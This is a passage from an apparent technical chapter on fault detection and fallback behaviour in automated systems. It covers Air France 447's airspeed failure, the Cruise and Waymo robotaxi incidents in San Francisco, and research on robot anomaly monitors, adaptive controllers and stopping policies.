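An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air. The difference between the pressure in the tube and that of the surrounding air gives the speed. The A330 has three probes, with electric heaters and drain holes. In high storm clouds, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater melts them and block it for a minute or two. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed.

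The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. As in the RECONFIGURE tests, this method can fail when several sensors are wrong at once. If the remaining two speeds also disagree, or the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers change to a different *control law*.

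A control law is the rule that turns movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. Under the A330's *normal law*, the computers also limit pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. Under the version of *alternate law* in effect after the handover on Flight 447, the stick controlled pitch much as before but moved the roll surfaces directly. Most of the limits were gone, so the pilots had to prevent a stall themselves, with only a warning to help them.

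### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 universal time, and two copilots remained. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic throttle disconnected soon after. A gust rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right. The copilot in the right-hand seat took control, moved the stick rapidly from side to side and also pulled it back. Within about ten seconds, the nose rose from its cruising angle of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees.

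| Time | Aircraft | Left-hand speed display | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Level at 35,000 feet | Starts to fail, later showing as little as 60 knots | Two short bursts within nine seconds |
| 2:10:36 | Climbing through about 37,000 feet | Correct again, at 223 knots | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | Still climbing, at about 37,500 feet | Correct | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:06 | Near its peak of 38,000 feet | Correct, at 185 knots; all three displays agree | Sounding |
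| 2:11:45 | Falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute | Invalid | Stops |
| About 2:12:17 | Still falling, as the pilot lowers the nose | Valid again | Returns |

The climb slowed the aircraft, as in the phugoid. Even when thrust equals drag, an aircraft flying at an airspeed of 460 knots loses about 80 knots in climbing 3,000 feet, and here the growing drag slowed it further. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot brought the nose down to about 6 degrees, but when the continuous stall warning began, he applied full thrust and pulled up again.

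The stall warning stopped during the fall, even though the wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure this angle, called the angle of attack, need a good flow of air, so the system ignored them when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning returned. It came back ten times. The BEA links two of those returns to nose-up movements, so the warning was not a consistent guide to which way to move the nose. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

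### Flying by known settings

Pilots can fly at a safe speed without an airspeed reading. At a given weight and altitude, each combination of pitch and thrust produces one steady speed, and the A330 measures pitch with inertial sensors that ice cannot block. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on this. If the fault endangers the flight, the crew turn off the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer). They then set pitch and thrust to memorized values, which at cruising altitude are 5 degrees and climb thrust. Once the flight is stable, they look up more exact values in a table. They can do all this before finding out which probe is wrong.

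Holding suitable settings would almost certainly have saved Flight 447. The BEA simulated the flight up to 2:10:54, when the fault was nearly over, and found that without pilot input the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed its pitch or height. The pilot still had to keep the wings level and restore the thrust. The automatic throttle had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, and it left the engine fans at 84 percent of their reference speed when level flight needed 95 percent.

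The BEA studied thirteen other airspeed failures on A330s and A340s, and they support this conclusion. In the longest, the speed reading was continuously invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes, and every crew got the autopilot back. Yet the investigators found no sign that any of these crews had used the procedure. The pilots mostly kept the aircraft near its cruising attitude or descended, which was enough.

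### A bad sensor or a failing aircraft

A display that falls to 60 knots could mean that a probe is blocked or that the aircraft is about to fall. Other evidence can separate the two. To lose 30 knots in one second, an aircraft would have to brake at about 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity, which everyone aboard would feel. The false speed also makes other readings implausible. The BEA gives the example of an A330 whose measured speed falls from 0.8 to 0.3 times the speed of sound:

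| Reading | True value | Displayed value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Height | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The clearest sign of the fault is the wind reading, which changes from a headwind to a 249-knot tailwind in a few seconds. Real wind cannot change that much so quickly. The computer calculates the wind by comparing airspeed with ground speed, and the inertial sensors still measure ground speed correctly, so the airspeed must be wrong.

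The altitude error is less obvious and may have done more harm. The flying pilot's display falsely showed a sudden drop of about 330 feet, and the BEA suggests he may have pulled up partly to return to his cruising altitude. The warehouse cart with the bad speed sensor also acts on a false reading.

The blocked probes also interfered with the first stall warnings, and the second copilot asked, "What is that?" In cruise, the warning sounds when the angle of attack rises about 1.5 degrees above normal, but the threshold is higher at lower speeds. When all three measured speeds dropped, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, so the warning stopped too early.

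Later the pilots faced the opposite problem, because the airspeed readings were correct again and the aircraft really was stalling. The flying pilot said he had the impression of speed, cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for an effect of flying too fast. One message on the warning screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Barthe writes in Airbus's safety magazine that the main difficulty with unreliable airspeed is detecting it quickly.

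### A handover without an explanation

A check designed to detect several blocked probes triggered the computers' change to alternate law, but no message to the crew reported blocked probes or unreliable speeds. The screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the protections. The second copilot read some of these aloud but found no procedure that fitted. Both pilots recognised within about ten seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

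The flight director also gave bad guidance. Its bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and came back automatically when two airspeeds matched. Before the fault, the bars had guided the pilot to hold his altitude. When they came back at 2:10:26, they guided him to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, close to the aircraft's current rate. As with the X-15's needle, the bars looked the same although their meaning had changed. The BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them, especially after the stall warning began.

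The second copilot also had trouble seeing what his colleague was doing, because moving one stick does not move the other. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was already falling, and the copilots could not explain how the trouble had begun. Remote operators of driverless cars may also have to make decisions without having seen what led up to them.

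The crew's training had not prepared them for this version of the fault. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but in that exercise the three airspeed readings went wrong together and set off no alarms, so the pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. On Flight 447 they faced a screen full of messages. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, and they had been expecting the stall warning.

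Airbus had rated sudden airspeed loss as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity, assuming that crews would be trained in the procedure. Airlines reported 16 cases on A330s and A340s between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. In March 2009 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) saw no need to make new probes compulsory. The safety case therefore depended on a procedure that crews seldom used, judging by the cases the BEA studied.

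### Strong action before a diagnosis

Unlike the United and DHL crews, the Air France crew had an aircraft that was flying steadily and a fault that would soon clear, so they would have lost almost nothing by making only small corrections for a minute. OPSGROUP's *I feel the need for reliable speed* similarly advises pilots to decide first whether the aircraft is safe and, if it is, to avoid abrupt changes of pitch or thrust.

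An Australian crew did much the same in 2015, when water in the pitot probes of an Airbus A320 disconnected its autopilot and automatic throttle at about 8,500 feet. The ATSB reports that the crew continued the climb and levelled off at 20,000 feet before working on the problem. They landed safely despite a six-second stall warning on the approach.

The BEA attributes the pilot's first, excessive pull on the stick to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. Both pilots of a TAM Airlines A330 also pulled up when its probes iced over in 2003, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then pushed down so hard in response to stall warnings that people aboard would have been briefly weightless. They recovered, and the plane's altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The investigators found it much harder to explain why the Air France pilot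 kept pulling.

The second copilot also acted before he understood the fault. He switched his colleague's display to the third set of probes just as the second set was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading.

Once the continuous stall warning began, however, the crew needed to act quickly. Lowering the nose was the better choice even if they doubted the warning, because nothing else would save the aircraft if it was stalling. A brief descent would probably have done little harm even if the aircraft was flying too fast, since drag on a modern airliner rises so steeply with speed that, according to the BEA, the plane can hardly exceed the speeds proved safe in testing.

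### Whether the autopilot should have stayed on

An autopilot without a valid airspeed could act on false readings faster than a pilot would notice, which is a good argument for disconnecting it. In two of the BEA's thirteen cases, the automatic throttle stayed on, and the engines' fan speed swung between 48 and 100 percent. In two cases, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The investigators warn that an autopilot in that situation could make control movements unsuited to the aircraft's true speed.

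This argument justifies switching off the functions that depend on airspeed. It is a weaker reason to hand everything to the pilots, because the inertial sensors were still measuring pitch and roll. A computer could have kept the wings level and held a known pitch and thrust.

Airbus had developed a backup speed display before the accident. FlightGlobal reported in 2006 that the display estimated speed from the angle of attack and showed pilots a green zone to stay in. Airbus planned to introduce it on new A330s later that year, but the aircraft that crashed had entered service in 2005. The display was for pilots and did not keep the autopilot running.

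In August 2009, EASA ordered airlines to replace the type of pitot probe the aircraft had carried. The BEA later made 41 recommendations to regulators and other authorities, on subjects including training, simulators, cockpit design and how the industry learns from incidents.

Airbus later gave the A350 better protection against airspeed failures, and Airbus' *Airspeed indication and autopilot* (2018) announced upgrades to bring the A320, A330 and A380 to a similar level. The newer system calculates a backup speed from sensors other than the pitot probes, so it can show which probe is wrong or replace all three. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) says that even the engines can supply this speed, since they are less sensitive to debris than a pitot probe. A contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe (2022) lists angle of attack, weight, load and satellite positioning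 among the inputs.

The backup speed can fail too. The autopilot and automatic throttle then remain available as long as the flaps and landing gear are up, according to Airbus, but they only hold the aircraft level and on its heading, with enough thrust to keep it near the middle of its flight envelope.

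## Driverless cars that stopped, pulled over or called for help

When Flight 447's autopilot disconnected, it left the aircraft to the pilots in the cockpit, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. Its designers therefore give it a fallback it can carry out alone, usually stopping or pulling over, and a way to call remote staff. Both have failed in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In December 2025, a power cut caused so many Waymo cars to request help at once that the remote staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

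### The conditions a driverless car is built for

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a company has designed its car to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves each company's domain. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing that the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires companies with driverless passenger services to disclose their domains publicly. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, covers what companies must file when they change their domains.

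The industry standard SAE J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as the state a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. In a car with no driver, the automated system is responsible for reaching that state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates the requirement. The standard requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest option available.

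Cruise graded its fallbacks by how much the car could still do. After a minor fault, the car finished its trip and went in for repair. After a more serious one, it pulled over at the roadside. If part of its main driving system failed, it slowed gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as intersections. If the whole system failed, it braked quickly in its lane. The car's response to a collision followed separate rules and depended partly on what it had hit and on which side.

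### Cruise: a pullover with a person under the car

Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted technical review of the crash, written by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
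|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands about 21 feet ahead, the last moment at which braking could avoid her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
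| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the positions it had tracked just before. But the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and treated the impact as a side collision. This triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

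The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on to look for a better one, reaching 7.7 mph. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

The car lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect which fallback it chose, because its collision rules treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person. It still moved off after hitting her because it relied on a wrong estimate of where she was.

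The decision rule used earlier for alarms suggests that, if driving over a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is under it is below about 1 in 10,000. When the tracker has just lost track of a possible person at the front bumper, its data cannot show that the chance is that low.

Koopman recommends that a driverless car wait briefly for remote staff to connect after any collision it detects. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that the designers may have favoured quick pullovers because earlier Cruise cars had drawn public criticism for stopping and blocking traffic.

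The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet. The check that ended it compared the left rear wheel's rotation with that of the other wheels, so it did not depend on the cameras, the lidar or the map. Like the residuals in fault-tolerant control, the mismatch showed that something was wrong without identifying the cause. The car moved for about four seconds before the mismatch triggered the stop, then took another three to come to rest.

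Exponent found no broken hardware or software faults behind the crash, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have prevented it. Exponent also judged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

On 24 October, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped Cruise's driverless service. The DMV found the cars unsafe for public use and said Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at their first meeting. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said the new version would have kept the car stationary. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

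### Waymo: a power cut and a queue

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

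By Waymo's account, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. At 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service nine minutes later.

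The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, staff or emergency workers moved it. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams that had nothing to do with dark signals.

Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times during the event. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times. The authority's summary of a city hearing in March 2026 also lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

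Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, an official said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Dispatchers therefore had trouble telling Waymo which cars were blocking fire engines. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo did not say in its filing whether that delayed any requests.

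Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His view largely fits the numbers. The cars handled dark traffic signals thousands of times, but Waymo had designed the confirmation step for conditions in which few cars needed it at once.

### Why the queue grew so fast

In a *common-mode* shift, one event changes conditions for many agents at once. To see how this affects remote staff, suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each asks for help once every two hours on average, so 400 requests arrive per hour. Ten operators, each taking about a minute per request, can answer 600 an hour.

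If the requests are independent, their number varies little from hour to hour. A random count that averages 400 has a standard deviation of √400 = 20, so an hour with more than 600 requests would be more than ten standard deviations above the average. The company could reasonably conclude that ten operators were plenty.

A power cut removes the independence. If every car now asks three times as often, 1,200 requests arrive per hour. Standard queueing formulas, which assume random arrivals and varying handling times, give these waits:

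| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67% | 3 seconds |
| 570 | 95% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 590 | 98% | 5 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1,200 | 200% | Grows without limit |

In the last row, the backlog grows by 600 requests an hour. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes about ten minutes to reach an operator. After half an hour, the wait is about 30 minutes.

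In a real fleet the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Each moving car in the example sends 1.5 requests an hour and the operators can handle 600 an hour, so the queue levels off when only 400 cars are still moving. The other 400 are each stopped for about 40 minutes.

Stopped cars also hold up moving ones. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. Handling each car separately through remote assistance works badly in such a jam.

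### Local authority, triage and withdrawal

Waymo's main remedy gives the cars more authority to act alone. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there do not need to ask about dark signals, Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the example, this would have to remove more than half of the requests to bring them below capacity, and removing two thirds would restore the three-second wait. The mark also helps because a car's own sensors can't show whether one bulb has failed or a third of the city has lost power. But a wrong mark, or a flaw in how the cars cross dark junctions, would then affect the whole fleet without a human check.

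Waymo also told the city that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems. Triage changes who waits without adding capacity. If a tenth of the requests in the example came from cars blocking a junction or a fire engine, and operators answered those first, those cars would wait less than ten seconds on average, even with every operator busy. The other cars would wait longer. Triage works only if someone knows which cars are in the way, so the jammed telephone line mattered. Waymo says it has given the line's dispatchers more training.

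The third remedy is to take cars off the road earlier. Ten operators can handle at most 400 cars if each car requests help 1.5 times an hour, so the company in the example would have to withdraw half its fleet. This helps even if nobody knows why the cars are requesting help. Returning cars to a depot is slow because they also have to cross dark junctions, so parking them nearby is quicker. In December, Waymo started calling some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had also lost power.

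Waymo has added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Pooling requests across the fleet makes such a rise easy to detect. In the example, a CUSUM detector with the earlier threshold of 13.8 nats would detect the jump from 400 to 1,200 requests an hour in under two minutes. In December, such an alarm would have let Waymo suspend service less than an hour sooner, because it did so 55 minutes after the surge began, whereas it had almost six hours' notice from the dark signals themselves.

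Outsiders cannot yet check how well these changes would work, because that depends on how many remote operators Waymo has for each car, which Waymo declined to tell the city. According to CBT News, the DMV said after the outage that it was writing rules for remote fleet operators.

After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Stopping and waiting also uses up a reserve, in this case electric charge. In November, Waymo tracked a storm in advance, reduced its fleet and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* mentions two cars that got into trouble on flooded streets, one of which blocked an intersection.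 That is far fewer than in December, but a forecast flood is an easier test than a sudden power cut.

### The case for cautious stopping

A car that stops when it is unsure usually delays other people, while a car that wrongly drives on can kill someone. At a dark junction, crossing traffic may not stop, so it is worth waiting a few seconds for a remote operator to check. Cruise's car would have done the least harm if it had stayed where it first stopped. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's own data, its cars cause significantly fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Stopping when in doubt may be part of the reason.

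The argument for stopping is strongest for one car on a quiet street. Other drivers can go around one stopped car but not several hundred, and the next car to stop may block the last route for an ambulance. After an earthquake, the roads would matter even more and remote staff might be unreachable. A fleet operator therefore has to weigh the harm of stopping across the whole fleet, and give it more weight when many cars are likely to stop together. A car also does much less harm waiting at the kerb before a dark junction than in the middle of it, provided it has checked that it can move to the kerb safely.

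Making cars more decisive also has risks. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nothing links these faults to the changes Waymo made after the power cut, but in both cases the cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out.

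## Robots and learned controllers: detecting a shift and adapting to it

Engineers wrote the rules that told Cruise's cars when to pull over, so after the crash they could find the rule that had failed and change it. A robot whose policy is a trained neural network has no such rule. The network turns sensor readings into motor commands using thousands or millions of numbers, none of which stands for a particular leg or wheel. If a leg breaks, the robot needs new commands, and nobody can find them by reading the network. Experiments show that robots can sometimes find commands that work, but that detecting a change is often much easier than responding to it well.

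### A walking robot that searched for a new gait

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) had an early success in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They damaged a six-legged robot and let it find a new way to walk by trial and error.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait. A standard search over all 36 numbers found no working gait, so the team did most of the searching beforehand, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. They described each gait by the fraction of time each leg spends on the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives 15,625 combinations. The search found a gait for about 13,000 of these and recorded its speed. This took millions of simulated trials, but it only has to be done once for each robot design.

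The result is a map that predicts how fast each gait will be. When the real robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait, measures its speed with a depth camera and corrects the map. A statistical model called a Gaussian process extends the correction to similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the prediction for gait x after one test of gait t is

new(x) = map(x) + s(x, t) · (measured(t) − map(t))

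where s is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on the broken leg, and the robot manages 0.05. The prediction for a gait with similarity 0.8 falls by 0.20, while one with similarity 0.1 loses only 0.025. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits. The search also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain, and it ends when a tested gait exceeds 90 percent of the best speed the map still predicts.

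| Condition | Standard gait, metres per second | Gait found by the search (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When the robot was damaged, the median search took 66 seconds and eight trials. The robot never identified which leg was broken. Cully and colleagues ran each condition 40 times, so the result is well supported for this robot. But the method needs a reliable measure of performance, and would probably have failed if the damage had also affected the depth camera. It also needs a robot that can withstand failed trials.

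### Detecting a change in a trained robot

Many robots have no continuous measure of performance, such as walking speed, so their designers add a separate monitor. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A second network learns in simulation what the robot's joint and motion readings normally look like. Fifty times a second, it calculates how improbable each new reading is. The alarm goes off if any one reading is far more improbable than it ever was in normal runs, or if the average improbability across all readings is too high. Checking each reading separately improved detection considerably, because a fault often affects only a few readings and averaging them with the rest makes it harder to detect.

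The team set the thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot. They then recorded 15 normal runs and 63 with problems such as collisions, extra loads, motor failures and noisy sensors. The monitor, combined with a simple check for readings outside their normal range, caught 56 of the 63 problems and raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs. None of the three older detectors caught more than 18 problems. The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate, because one false alarm in 15 runs is consistent with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 30 percent.

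The monitor also helps to diagnose the fault afterwards. A language model receives a camera image and a summary of the readings that contributed most to the alarm, then chooses among 21 possible causes. Its first choice was right in 12 of 16 cases, and the true cause was always among its top three. During the event itself, the alarm can only trigger a response that engineers prepared in advance, such as stopping, a controlled fall or a recovery movement.

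Other detectors try to predict whether the robot will fail at its task. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms run by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network computes a risk score at each moment from the model's internal activity. A conformal method, related to the tests described earlier, uses successful runs to set the alarm threshold. The threshold is reliable only if later runs resemble those runs, and clutter or a reworded instruction can make them differ.

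The team therefore trained the detector and set its threshold using data that also included runs with extra objects and reworded instructions. This improved detection in both simulations and with both policies on a real arm. For one of the real policies, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73, because about 58 percent of the attempts failed. With the other policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for predicting failure every time.

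F1 overstates the value of a constant alarm, which would be useless because the robot could never do any work. The detector's scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor choices. Still, failing to beat such a simple rule is a bad sign for anyone who wants to use the detector to stop a robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change and may miss changes unlike those they added.

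### Why a novelty score does not say what to change

A typical novelty detector turns recent observations into a list of numbers, h, and measures how far it is from the average for normal conditions, μ:

d = ‖h − μ‖

Suppose the warehouse cart drifts to one side because a wheel is dragging. A dragging left wheel and a dragging right wheel can give the same d but need opposite steering corrections. Keeping the whole list h would show which way the cart drifts. But the agent would still need information about how its commands affect the damaged cart, which a detector trained only to recognise normal data has not learned.

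Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, measured this gap using a simulated two-legged walker controlled from camera images. When the walker's torso became several times heavier, a simple detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate caught more than 95 percent of the changed data. It worked even for torso weights that Zhao had not used to set it up. But eight methods did little better than chance at distinguishing these new weights from the ones used in setup.

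Zhao then tried several ways of using the alarm. Penalising plans that led to unusual states did not help, because it gave the planner no better alternative. The most reliable method left the original controller unchanged and added a correction from a small separate network:

a = a₀ + Δa

Here a₀ is the original controller's action and Δa is the correction. NASA's neural networks on the F-15 also added corrections to a fixed controller. Zhao's correction networks learned from pairs of actions, one from a more successful stretch of walking and one from a less successful one. The networks applied corrections only when the detector detected a known kind of change.

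When the walker's torso was three or five times its normal weight, the corrections raised its average score by 5 to 8 points, from about 27. The gain was statistically clear over 30 runs per condition, but it was small, and the walker still failed. The same controller scores about 975 after a mild change such as doubling the damping in the joints.

The method did worse when Zhao cut the motors' gearing to 30 percent of normal, which weakens them much as a fault might. The average score was 65 without the correction and 17 points lower with it, although chance could explain the difference. The uncorrected walker sometimes coped fairly well and sometimes failed completely, so the differences between its good and bad runs were mostly noise, and the correction network learned from that noise.

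### Repairing a policy without a teacher

To learn a correction after a fault, a robot needs some idea of the right action, and there may be nobody to supply it. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) get this information from a group of networks that each receive a different random part of the sensor data. If one sensor breaks, the networks that do not use it can still produce sensible commands.

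Each network proposes a command μ and a variance σ², which is larger when the network is less sure. The controller combines the proposals one at a time. If the combined command so far is m, with variance v, the next proposal changes it as follows:

k = v / (v + σ²)

m ← m + k · (μ − m)

Suppose m is 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and the next network outputs 1.0 with a variance of 0.09. Then k is 0.1 and the new command is 0.28, so the high-variance network has little effect. After every step, training also moves each network's output slightly towards the final command, with more weight on networks that had less influence on it.

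Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by adding a constant error to one joint-angle reading, which stopped it from walking. No version recovered without further training. After 100 episodes of training, the groups whose networks each received about 50 or 70 percent of the sensor data had returned close to their original performance, but a group whose networks all received every reading never recovered.

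When the researchers forced a different reading to zero, the method recovered only some of the lost performance. In a third test, with growing noise on two sensors, a simulated running robot travelled further before collapsing when it used the method. All these results come from simulation, and nobody has tried the method on several different sensor faults at once. A damaged physical robot also might not survive a hundred episodes of practice.

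### How learning on the job can go wrong

The first danger is a *self-confirming error*, in which a policy trains on its own mistakes. Suppose the right command is 0, and a controller averages the outputs of ten equally confident networks. Seven output 0, and three that rely on a broken sensor output 1, so the average is 0.3. If all ten then train towards 0.3, they will eventually agree on it. A monitor that measures disagreement would then indicate a recovery, even though the command is still off by 0.3.

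Giving more weight to confident networks helps if the mistaken ones report high uncertainty. If the three mistaken networks have nine times the variance of the others, and each vote's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, the average falls to about 0.05. But Munn and colleagues warn that learned policies can stay confident in conditions they never trained for. The networks can also all be wrong at once if they all receive the faulty reading, which may be why the group with full sensor data never recovered.

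A second danger is that training a network only on the new conditions can ruin its skill in the old ones, because the same weights control its behaviour in both. This forgetting would matter for a robot that picks up a heavy load and later puts it down. When Zhao retrained the whole walking controller for a heavy torso, its score with a normal torso fell by 20 points in one set of tests and by 50 in another. A single correction network that acted in all conditions lowered the normal score by 410 points.

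Small add-on networks reduce the risk because engineers can remove them. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe a general move towards such reversible additions. They also note that some forgetting is necessary when the world keeps changing. But they found that existing systems have no explicit safeguard against an update that erases a safety-critical skill.

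The third danger is unsafe exploration. Cully's algorithm deliberately tries gaits with uncertain results and ranks them only by speed, so it does not avoid gaits that might break a second leg. That was acceptable for a small six-legged robot, but a humanoid that tries eight gaits may fall several times. A trial can also worsen the damage, as the last attempt to free the stabiliser did on Alaska 261.

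A controller can also adapt without any change to its network. In *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Giral, Gómez and colleagues (2024) trained a drone controller that uses the recent flight history to adjust its commands. It learned by copying a teacher network that was given the exact damage in each simulated flight. In simulation, it stabilised a drone with a damaged wing, whereas a standard autopilot crashed.

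Because its weights stay fixed, this controller cannot lose what it learned or pick up errors from further training. However, it was trained only on simulated damage, in which, for example, drag could triple and control surfaces could lose up to half their effect. Like any passive design, it could fail when a fault falls outside the range it was trained on.

### Teaching a robot to stop

When adaptation is too risky, a robot can stop, but it must still do something with its arm and whatever it is holding. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, using simulated robot arms and forbidden tasks. They wanted the retrained policy to stop even halfway through a task, so in each test the original policy began the forbidden task and the retrained policy then took over.

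Their method teaches the robot to hold still when given the forbidden task. The researchers keep the images and instruction from demonstrations of that task but replace the actions. The policy predicts eight actions at a time, and the new target for all eight is no arm movement and the gripper command from the first of the original eight. A robot carrying a bottle therefore learns to keep gripping it.

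"No movement" is not the same as an output of zero, because the policy's outputs are on a rescaled range. If q₁ and q₉₉ are the low and high ends of the usual movement in one direction, the output that stands for no movement is

h = 2 · (0 − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

For a movement that usually ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, h is −0.5. An output of 0 would move the arm by 0.2 at every step.

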